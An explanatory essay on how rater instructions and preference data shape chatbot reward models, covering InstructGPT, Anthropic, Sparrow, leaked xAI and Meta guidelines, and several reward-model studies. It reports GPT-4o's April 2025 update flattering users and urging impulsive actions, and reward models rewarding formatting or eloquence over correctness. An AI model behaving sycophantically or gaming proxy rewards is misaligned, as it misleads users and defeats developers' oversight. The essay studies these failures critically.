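OpenAI's published instructions, which raters used in the final evaluation, define helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. For most tasks, "being harmless and truthful is more important than being helpful". Raters could reverse this order if one output was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as therapy or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were told to ask themselves which output they would rather get from a customer assistant.

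OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first during training, but not during evaluation. Suppose a user asks for a letter that overstates their income for a loan application. Reply A provides the letter, while reply B declines to inflate the figure and offers an accurate letter. Raters should prefer A under the training instructions and B under the evaluation instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues explain that any other order of priorities in training would have required difficult decisions about when the model should refuse. But they put truth and harmlessness first in the evaluation because "this is what we really care about". So where the qualities conflicted, they trained InstructGPT on one definition of a good answer and tested it on another, much as Hekler's team did on purpose in their work on moles.

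Smaller instructions to raters can also affect how a model behaves. OpenAI asked raters to reward humility about what the model knew, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions.

Anthropic's researchers said they mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", but their guidance described a good assistant in some detail. The expanded instructions for the helpfulness task said that the assistant should be polite and friendly, admit that it couldn't look things up, and never condone "obviously bad or illegal behavior". They counted an assistant as dishonest if it claimed to have a son who was good with animals, even if its advice on introducing a dog to a cat was sound. A later message to selected raters suggested treating all factual mistakes as harmful, "or just" confident ones, which left raters to choose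 between two definitions of harm.

Raters did not always follow this guidance. They often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, even though the instructions warned raters to be very suspicious of links because the model often invented them.

Most of the value choices in Sparrow were in its 23 rules, and raters had no say in whether those rules were good. One rule barred Sparrow from offering financial advice but allowed it to answer general questions about investment. This protects users from bad advice but makes Sparrow less useful to someone who can't afford an adviser. Another rule barred it from claiming to have opinions or feelings. The researchers drew the rules from earlier work on harmful language and consulted a lawyer on medical, legal and financial advice.

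### What has come out since 2025

Some of the most detailed recent evidence comes from leaks. In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* described a document that xAI gave to the raters, or "tutors", who train its chatbot Grok. The document lists ten principles, including "be unbiased" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge", and marks sample replies as good examples or violations.

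One sample question asks whether it is possible to be racist against white people. The reply says yes, then adds that racism is often systemic and may affect marginalised groups differently. The document marks this as a violation because the answer should have remained "a hard yes". A tutor who thought the addition was accurate would still have to reject it, so the tutor's job here is to extend the designers' judgement.

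The document marks another reply, about US border policy, as a violation because it left out the government's critics and so failed to give different viewpoints equal value. But tutors must also reject replies that say both sides have merit "when, in fact, they do not". They therefore have to know which disputes have two reasonable sides, which they can't work out from either principle.

One xAI worker told Business Insider that the training process seemed designed to filter out people with left-leaning beliefs. Another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work". CBS News similarly describes manuals of preferred ethical stances as a standard part of training chatbots. According to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025), xAI later cut about a third of its data-labelling team, mostly generalists, to focus on specialists. Specialists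 can give better evidence about facts, but we can't tell from this change what xAI instructs them to do.

In August 2025, Reuters reported on Meta's internal "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that defines what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, which allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

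The evidence about Google's instructions is older, from when its chatbot was still called Bard. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes guidelines that instructed raters to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, and that said "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In one example, raters were asked to judge advice on the dosage of a blood pressure drug, a factual question that calls for a pharmacist. Raters at the contractor GlobalLogic have since worked on Gemini, according to The Nation (2025), which notes that Google doesn't publish how many such contractors it uses.

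Much about current practice therefore remains private. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, told Business Insider that little is known about how companies such as OpenAI and Meta train chatbots on polarising subjects. Business Insider's account of the xAI leak includes principles and examples, but not agreement rates or how xAI combined its tutors' ratings. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, understands why Meta kept its standards confidential. But he considers such documents some of the best evidence of how a chatbot can be expected to behave, and wants companies to be more open about them.

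### When a project mixes up the jobs

A project can undermine itself by giving raters two incompatible jobs, which Coyne calls *self-defeat*. OpenAI wanted raters who could recognise speech that offends different groups, and it asked candidates which groups they could do this for. But it also screened them for agreement with its researchers, with a cutoff of 75%. Suppose the researchers flag 40 of 100 test items as sensitive, and a candidate flags the same 40 plus 30 more that people in her community would find insulting. She agrees with the researchers on only 70 items and falls below the cutoff because she noticed things they had missed.

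Coyne considers the self-defeat in InstructGPT minor, and it may be defensible. If the designers want to follow the community's view of what is offensive, a rater who reports that view also extends the designers' judgement. But the screening test should then measure how well candidates know the community's view.

*Fragmentation* happens when instructions are so vague that raters interpret their task in different ways. Coyne's example is OpenAI's request for outputs that are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whose standards to apply. This example is fairly weak, because the instructions also define all three words and explain how to trade them off. Anthropic's dataset is a better example, because some raters could have judged by what they guessed Anthropic wanted and others by their own consciences, and only some of them received the later message about factual mistakes.

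Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why raters often disagree. An experiment with the chatbot Sparrow offers some support. Raters judged the same conversations against one general rule, not to say anything harmful, and against specific rules about things like threats and stereotypes. Agreement on whether Sparrow had broken the general rule was 0.37 by Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.53 for whether it had broken any of the specific ones. However, the specific rules were also clearer, so raters might have disagreed less even if they all understood their job in the same way. The specific rules also missed some kinds of harm, which appeared in at least 19 of the 566 conversations where raters tried to provoke harm of any kind.

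*Misattribution* occurs when a company publicly describes raters as having a role they didn't really have. Coyne worries that companies will use this to shift responsibility, by crediting experts or the public with decisions that the designers controlled. xAI's leaked document suggests a possible case. Elon Musk, who founded the company, has said he wants a "maximum truth-seeking AI", which might lead users to think that xAI's tutors supply evidence about what is true. But if the document already prescribes the answer, tutors who repeat it add no evidence, however many there are. xAI could reply that its prescribed answers are true. Some may well be, but xAI would have to support them with arguments rather than its tutors' ratings.

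### Should the designers or the public decide?

Designer control makes it easier to apply one standard consistently. When a rule turns out badly, the designers can change it and correct the affected labels. Designer control also keeps responsibility in one place, because a company that wrote the answers itself can't claim, as it could if it had deferred to independent raters, that it had good reason not to interfere. Coyne adds that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak to customers.

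Meta's standards show that designer control can make a company accountable, but only if outsiders can find out what the designers decided. Critics knew whom to blame because named departments had approved a written rule. In a letter to Meta, Senator Markey's office pointed out that even the company's chief ethicist had reportedly reviewed it. But the office also complained that Meta hadn't revised the rules until Reuters exposed them.

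The case for public authority begins with how many people a chatbot affects. A few employees may decide how it discusses abortion or immigration with millions of users who never chose them. Even if those employees are wise, that doesn't give them the right to settle such questions for everyone else. Glaese and colleagues accept part of this argument and call for users and affected groups to help write future rules. Ouyang and colleagues warn that wider participation has limits, since no model can satisfy everyone's preferences at once.

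None of the three 2022 projects came close to meeting Coyne's conditions for authority, and none claimed to. Twenty prolific crowdworkers are not a sample of the public. Even a random panel of 20 would be a crude sample, because if the public were evenly split on a question, anywhere from 30% to 70% of the panel could easily say yes.

Coyne's main example of the authority model is "jury learning" (Gordon et al., 2022). This method predicts how each rater in a dataset would label something, then lets the developer choose which groups sit on the jury and in what proportions. This is a good way to make the choice of raters visible. But a developer who can pick the jury keeps most of the power, so the method gives authority to the public only if someone else chooses the jury's composition or the developer commits to a representative one.

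For most everyday questions about tone and format, designer control seems a reasonable default, provided the company publishes its instructions. The case for public authority is stronger on contested political questions, but such authority requires a real selection process and a commitment to accept unwelcome results. Hiring a more diverse group of contractors doesn't provide either.

### A different job for each quality

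Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role separately for each aspect of a response. Designers would set its style, people with relevant knowledge would check its facts, a sample of the community would judge whether it is offensive, and representatives of the public would decide whether it should take a stance on political controversies.

Suppose a user has missed a blood pressure tablet and asks whether to take two today. Pharmacists can check whether the reply is medically correct, the company can decide how chatty it should be, and a sample of older people can judge a joke about forgetfulness. Splitting the questions this way is better than asking one crowdworker which of two replies is best overall.

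It is less clear who should decide whether the chatbot ought to answer at all or suggest asking a doctor, as Sparrow's rules required. The answer depends partly on facts, such as how often people misunderstand the advice, and partly on how much risk people should be free to take. Pharmacists have no special authority on the question of risk, and a public vote can't settle the factual one. Coyne's example of a political controversy, whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election, has the same problem. He would let the public decide, but a vote to refuse would withhold a fact that the public can't change.

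Some evidence suggests that separating qualities helps a model learn. Glaese and colleagues trained one classifier to predict breaches of each rule and another to predict only whether a conversation broke any rule, using the same conversations and labels. The rule-by-rule classifier predicted whether any rule was broken with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the general one. They trained the two classifiers with different methods, so separating the rules may not explain the whole difference. Different qualities don't always need separate models, either. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, but one trained on both did well.

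The scores still have to be combined, and Coyne acknowledges that his proposal leaves this unresolved. Sparrow shows how much can depend on it. To choose between several possible replies, it used the formula

score = P × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where P is the predicted chance that raters would prefer the reply to an average one, and each p is the predicted chance that it follows one of n rules. Every rule has the same weight, whether it concerns threats or financial advice, and that weight shrinks as the list grows.

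Suppose a reply has a 90% chance of breaking one rule, such as a rule against threats, and is certain to follow the rest. With five rules, it beats an average reply that follows all of them only if raters would prefer it more than 79% of the time, but with 23 rules the threshold falls to 55%. Adding 18 rules that neither reply breaks therefore makes it much easier for a popular reply to win even if it contains a threat.

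Coyne points out that any system with a single reward has to weigh qualities somehow, and that his three jobs apply to this decision too, since designers, experts or the public could choose the weights. Scoring qualities separately at least lets people see the weights and argue about them. But if the public decides what counts as offensive and the designers can reduce the weight on offensiveness to almost nothing, the public has only given advice. A company that wants to give the public authority over one quality has to fix that quality's weight beforehand or let the public set the weight too.

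## What do reward models learn that the instructions never mention?

Raters read the instructions, but a reward model trains only on the prompts, the responses and the raters' choices. Any difference between responses that helps predict those choices can therefore affect the model's scores, even if the instructions don't mention it and no rater cared about it.

Suppose raters always choose the correct answer, regardless of formatting. Suppose also that the answers come from two chatbots, and the better one uses more bullet points, so when only one answer in a pair has them, that answer is correct 80% of the time. A reward model that can't judge correctness does best by predicting that the answer with bullet points will win 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it does this by giving bullet points a bonus of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points. In the next stage of training, the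 language model gets the same bonus for adding bullet points to wrong answers.

### Finding the features behind raters' choices

Researchers used to guess which features raters might prefer that the instructions never mentioned, such as length or politeness, and then test for them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that finds candidate features in the feedback data.

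The researchers first turn each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. The result represents how the two responses differ, but people can't interpret its individual numbers. To get numbers that people can interpret, the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts its input into a new list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from that list. "Sparse" means that most numbers in the new list must be zero. Here the list has 32 numbers, called features, and only about four are non-zero for a typical pair. This restriction pushes each feature to represent one recognisable kind of difference, such as one response using more emojis.

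GPT-5 then looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference between the responses in a few words. To test the description, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs and decides which response in each pair fits it better. The researchers keep a description only if these decisions correlate significantly with the feature's values.

Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to the raters' choices:

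P(A beats B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here σ is the logistic function, z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. If β is positive, raters tended to choose the response with more of the feature. Raters often prefer longer answers, so without ℓ, any feature that is more common in longer answers would seem to be preferred too.

The researchers convert β into a change in win rate. This is how often a response should win when it has more of the feature than its rival, minus how often it should win when it has less. For example, a change of −31 points for refusals means a refusal beats a non-refusal of the same length about 34.5% of the time and loses 65.5% of the time.

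Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The features alone predicted raters' choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. By their calculation, the features captured 67% of the reward model's gain over chance. The other third remains unexplained, and the results don't cover mathematics or code, where raters' choices may depend mainly on correctness.

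The descriptions also fit many of the reasons raters gave. In one dataset, some raters had explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

### A choice can only reveal what the responses vary

If two replies both recommend a beach holiday, we can't tell from a rater's choice between them whether the rater would rather go to the mountains. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish a dataset's *measurable* preferences (the ways its responses differ) from its *expressed* preferences (the differences that predict raters' choices).

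Raters for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values, but they saw different kinds of responses. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models. On topics such as abortion, these responses often differed in whether they answered at all, so PRISM mainly measured preferences about tone, style and refusal. Community Alignment used one model and prompted it to write four responses with "diverse values". They were fairly consistent in style but differed in content, such as whether they brought up social justice or gave practical steps instead of advice about mindset.

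A reward model trained on PRISM would learn a good deal about when to refuse and much less about which values to emphasise. The method used to generate responses therefore helps define "better" in practice, though rater instructions don't usually mention it. A developer can check its influence before paying raters, because finding and describing the features of the responses doesn't require labels.

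### What raters rewarded

These are some of the expressed preferences that Movva and colleagues found.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
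| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena is a website where members of the public type a prompt, see replies from two chatbots and vote for one. Its voters tended to vote against refusals, while Anthropic's raters tended to favor them. When win rates are converted into ideal Bradley–Terry scores, a refusal loses about 0.64 points on LMArena and gains about 0.28 in Anthropic's data. The LMArena feature is broader because it covers refusals in general, but the researchers found that most of its strongest examples were justified refusals of toxic requests, and that the winning reply often contained unsafe material.

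The result for uncertainty in Anthropic's data is surprising because the instructions described in the previous section called for an assistant that admitted what it couldn't do. Raters may have had good reason to reject evasive answers to simple questions, but a reward model can learn to penalise doubt in general. Movva and colleagues cite earlier research which found that training on this dataset makes models overconfident.

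The researchers read the examples and concluded that the large penalty for sustainability arose because raters disliked the topic when it was irrelevant to what the user had asked. The raters' politics probably don't explain it, since 75% of Community Alignment's raters placed themselves in the centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant, such as when someone asks how to heat their house with lower emissions.

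All these figures are correlations, so we can't establish from them that a rater would have chosen differently if the response had lacked the feature but was otherwise the same. The features may not have motivated the raters, but a reward model can still learn from the correlations, as happened with the bullet points.

### Reversing a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to change what a reward model learned. They swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest. When a small reward model was trained on the edited data, its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would have scored 25%. Accuracy on the other parts of the test did not change significantly.

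The original score of 8.9% is far below chance, which shows that the reward model had learned something about refusals. It had learned LMArena voters' preference so well that it usually chose the answer the test counted as wrong.

The experiment is good evidence that a small share of the labels can control an important behaviour. It doesn't show that the voters made mistakes, although Movva and colleagues call these votes "misaligned". The voters were never asked to apply a safety policy, and many presumably voted for the reply they wanted. Swapping the labels replaced their judgement with the researchers', which matches how the test scores replies. That is sensible for a company that has to prevent its chatbot from giving dangerous help, but it would falsify the results of a study of what LMArena users want.

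The same choice affects public rankings, because LMArena also uses its votes to rank chatbots. When the researchers redid the calculation with the swapped votes, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to raise its expected win rate against an opponent that previously had the same rating from 50% to about 66%.

### Intended and unintended features

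Raters' choices show only what a reward model could learn. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) examines reward models' scores to find out what the models did learn. It distinguishes *target* features, which developers want a model to reward, from *spoiler* features, which the model picks up by accident.

Researchers compared two versions of an open reward model, one of which had also been trained on Anthropic's 2022 data. GPT-4 Turbo marked which of 19 features each text had. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoilers", features the model was not meant to learn. The researchers then estimated how many points each feature added to a score when the prompt and the other features stayed the same.

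| Feature | Points added before training on Anthropic's data | Points added after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |

Training on preferences reversed the penalty for harmlessness and reduced the bonus for eloquence, which was much of what its designers wanted. But the bonus for eloquence was still almost 40% as large as the one for harmlessness, and a language model can get it by writing more eloquently without becoming any safer. When the researchers rewrote texts in a more positive tone, the reward model's scores often moved further from the raters' choices.

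The later model also scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the pairs in Anthropic's data. The labels may partly explain this. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. Anthropic's raters agreed with its own researchers 63% of the time, so a reward model that matched every label would have learned many judgements that the researchers didn't share.

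The line between target and spoiler is a choice. Revel and colleagues count breaches of privacy among the spoilers, though many people would call such a breach a harm. Eloquence is also debatable as a spoiler, since a clearly written explanation is often more helpful than a clumsy one. A developer has to decide how much good writing should count before anyone can say a reward model gives it too much weight.

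### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

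OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

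A reward model can learn to favour flattery without anyone deciding to reward it. In an invented example, a user has quarrelled with their manager and plans to resign tonight. One reply suggests waiting until morning, and another calls the plan brave.

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests waiting | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Calls the plan brave | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the thumbs signal has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the cautious reply scores 1 − 0.8w and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3w. The cautious reply scores higher until w passes about 0.36, after which training favours the flattering one. Near that point, a small increase in w is enough to change which reply training favours, even if both signals stay the same.

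OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, which is more tentative than some retellings suggest. It says changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

The checks before release missed the problem partly because they relied on a signal used in training, as a test of the hospital algorithm against cost would. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at measures including their thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up would likely do well on that test. OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release the model measured sycophancy.

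Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers' complaint was vague, but they had spent time with the model and knew the Model Spec well, so they were directly judging whether the model behaved as it should. The more precise numbers came from proxies for that.

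In its first statement, reproduced in a post on its developer forum titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A click records only how someone feels on reading a reply. The user who resigned that night might rate the reply differently a month later. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

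### Would better data solve the problem?

One could argue that these problems come from poor data quality, because LMArena's voters are anonymous, people click thumbs-up carelessly, and Anthropic's data is old. If so, trained raters with clear instructions would produce labels that reflect what developers want.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset supports this view. Its raters scored replies from 0 to 4 on several qualities, using a written description of each score, and at least three people usually rated each reply. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that large reward models trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80% on a set of difficult chat comparisons. Similar models trained on Anthropic's much larger dataset scored no higher than 60%.

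The team also asked raters to compare replies and explain their choices. The guidelines ranked four criteria: following the prompt's instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. If two replies were otherwise tied, raters were supposed to choose the shorter one. Only 5.9% of their explanations mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or charm, and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user, so the raters seem to have followed the guidelines.

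These figures are encouraging, but they describe the reasons raters gave, which may not be why they chose as they did. A rater can prefer a reply because it is flattering and sincerely explain that it was more relevant. To check for this, a researcher would have to test which features predicted the choices, as Movva and colleagues did for other datasets.

Filtering also made HelpSteer2's raters appear to agree more than they did. The team kept the three most similar ratings for each pair, dropped pairs on which even those were far apart, and then dropped pairs with an average preference near zero. This raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.878, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The filtering probably removed many careless ratings, but it also removed cases where careful people disagree, just as the composite standard for cancer would have removed every disputed mole.

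Even clear instructions can leave out a rule that developers need. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reserves its top helpfulness score, a 4, for replies "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". By that wording, a full answer to a request for help with a burglary would earn a 4, and the helpfulness scale has no separate rule for such requests.

### Forty million comparisons

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for better data in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and had people and language models select and correct them. They also trained reward models on each popular public dataset separately and on all of them together, then gave every model the same seven tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

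| Training data | Predicting LMArena votes | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 LMArena votes | 69.4 | 74.5 | 58.4 | 61.7 |
| Harmlessness part of Anthropic's data | 41.9 | 51.3 | 56.3 | 44.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | 61.5 | 83.7 | 66.3 | 63.6 |
| Best single public dataset | 63.1 | 84.2 | 71.4 | 69.4 |
| All public datasets together | 65.5 | 79.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 |
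| Skywork's 26 million curated comparisons | 77.3 | 96.4 | 92.8 | 85.8 |

More data alone didn't help. Combining all the public datasets gave a slightly lower average than the best single dataset. In a separate experiment, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a small, carefully chosen set brought almost no improvement.

Curating the training data improved Skywork's reward model a great deal and made it less sensitive to unintended features such as style. RM-Bench tests whether style misleads a reward model, and its hardest questions pair a correct but plain reply with a wrong but polished one. Skywork's model answered 86.5% of these correctly, while the best of nine earlier models got 62.8%, so reward models are not bound to favor bullet points and polished prose over correctness. Skywork's model also predicted LMArena votes better than the model trained on those votes did.

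The gain depended heavily on how the raters worked. When they saw only the conversation and the two replies, their ratings raised the average score by 0.4 points. When they also had criteria written for each comparison and could check facts with search engines and language models, the gain was 3.2 points. Part of this improvement came from checking facts more carefully. But the criteria also told raters what a good answer to that prompt should contain, so the data was better partly because the label was defined in more detail.

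### What curation leaves undecided

The first two rows of the table show a conflict that more careful labeling alone can't fix. A reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons predicted only 41.9% of LMArena votes correctly, which is worse than guessing. Differences in the prompts may explain some of that, but the two groups of raters also rewarded different things, and removing every careless label from both datasets would make that difference clearer.

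Developers often mix such datasets anyway. Suppose half of the relevant comparisons come from LMArena, where refusals win 34.5% of the time, and half from Anthropic, where they win 57%. A reward model that can't tell the sources apart learns that refusals win about 46% of the time, a near-indifference that neither group expressed. If the sources look different, perhaps because one has more headings and lists, the model can predict the labels more accurately by using formatting to infer which group's preference applies. Whether it favors refusing or complying would then depend partly on formatting.

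In early experiments, Liu and colleagues noticed that reward models tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as text format, when the training data mixed pairs with opposite preferences. They give no figures and say they didn't study this enough, so it is a reason to look for the effect rather than proof that it is common. Writing down the intended preference for each pair beforehand helped them avoid conflicting preferences.

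Liu and colleagues' final system settles conflicts with a "gold" reward model trained on labels that people had checked. It keeps comparisons that agree with the gold model and can reverse ones that don't. When people reviewed a sample of the reversed labels, they agreed with 92% of the reversals. That is impressive for the comparisons with a right answer, which made up about three quarters of the total. For the rest, it shows that the system extends its raters' judgement consistently. There were fewer than 20 raters, including some of the paper's authors, and Liu and colleagues accept that their method may miss minority preferences. If the gold model were trained on labels from raters who thought chatbots refuse too often, the same system could reverse many of the labels on refusals that it kept here.

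## What is the right label when raters disagree or contradict themselves?

Suppose ten raters compare two replies, A and B, and six choose A. A developer could record that A is better, record that 60% of raters prefer it, or discard the result and rewrite the question. The right choice depends on why the other four chose B.

### Three explanations for a split vote

Raters in the minority may have made a mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) traces some disagreement to lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and administrative errors, which a developer can find and fix. When disagreement comes from such mistakes, a majority vote usually recovers the right answer. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues against treating disagreement as noise, but accepts that a majority vote makes sense for questions such as whether a picture contains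 a bird.

A majority vote removes only the mistakes that raters don't share. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error into item difficulty, raters' stable habits, and passing lapses. If a tired rater forgets that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, the others will outvote that rater. But if a claim that coffee cures depression misleads most raters in the same way, the majority label will be wrong.

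Alternatively, all ten raters may have read carefully and wanted different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In a sample of these disagreements, errors in the replies contributed to 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, while length contributed to 38% and 44%. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two replies were 356 and 53 words long. A rater who prefers the short one isn't wrong. Plank objects to majority votes because they discard information about such differences.

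Finally, some of the ten may have had no preference until someone asked, or may have understood "better" differently from the rest. The 60% figure would then be precise but wouldn't measure how many people hold a settled view.

### What training does with a 60–40 split

If six of ten raters choose A and four choose B, and a reward model trains on all ten votes, the Bradley–Terry formula scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This lead is the same whether the four who chose B barely cared or found A deeply offensive, because a vote doesn't record how strongly a rater feels.

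Training data often omits the split between raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that major public preference datasets contain either one rater's label or a single consensus label for each pair. After a majority vote, our pair is labelled "A". A bigger lead for A then always reduces the training loss, so the lead grows until something else stops it, usually *regularisation*, a penalty on extreme values. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write the penalty as λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, where the developer chooses λ. With this penalty, a model that scores only these two replies gives A the following leads.

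| λ | A's lead, training on all ten votes | A's lead, training on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 2.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 3.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.40 | 5.83 |

In the last column, the size of the lead depends on the developer's setting and no longer on the raters.

Real datasets contain many similar pairs, which reduces the effect. If opinion splits 60–40 on each pair and five new raters vote on each, replies like A win 68% of the majority votes, for a lead of 0.77. That is still nearly twice the lead implied by a 60–40 split, and larger panels exaggerate it further.

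Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, which use a five-point scale. Its scores for the two replies in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed, and by 1.34 points when each reply had raters who strongly preferred it. Training on every individual rating didn't solve the problem. Using a small score difference to identify disputed pairs worked slightly worse than guessing, although in theory it should mark them.

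With three or more replies, the winner can also depend on which other replies are included. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if all pairs are compared equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating each of the others. Suppose six raters rank three replies A, B, C, and four rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%, and the reward model scores B highest. Without C, A would have won, so a developer can reverse the result by adding a reply that every rater thinks is worse than B.

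The same paper shows how a majority with a mild preference can outweigh a minority that would benefit much more. A chatbot that helps with college applications asks users whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Suppose 80% of users find this slightly annoying and lose 1 point each, while 20% gain 20 points each because they can now afford to go. The information is worth 3.2 points to the average user, but the reward model penalises it by 1.39 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Asking people how much they care would provide some of the missing information, but it would reward exaggeration, and the paper warns that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

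### When one rater gives two answers

All of this assumes the raters had preferences to combine. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check this first. They draw on decades of survey research, beginning with a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. They sort raters' responses into four types and give examples from the PRISM dataset in which one person scored the same reply more than once.

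| Type | What the rater was doing | Example | Scores out of 100 | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without any real preference | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forming a view on the spot from whatever stood out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
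| Measurement artefact | Misreading or misunderstanding the task | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | Expressing a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection | 63, 85 | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

Four tests of a rater's consistency have been proposed: repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the replies, and ask several questions about the same value. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass all four, and so would one who always takes it to mean "comforting". A developer has to compare patterns of answers across groups, or ask raters what they meant, to discover that these two are answering different questions.

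In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases where one person rated very similar material twice, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. The replies were identical in only 65 of those 136, so some of the differences in score may have been justified. The researchers classified the 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and 1 genuine preference.

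These are shares of the contradictions, not of all ratings, and the labels are partly guesswork. No one can tell from a score of 10 for a polite greeting whether the rater had no preference, slipped with the mouse or was bored. The researchers relied on their own sense of which topics people could plausibly have preferences about, which helps explain why they labelled all 18 contradictions about greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes.

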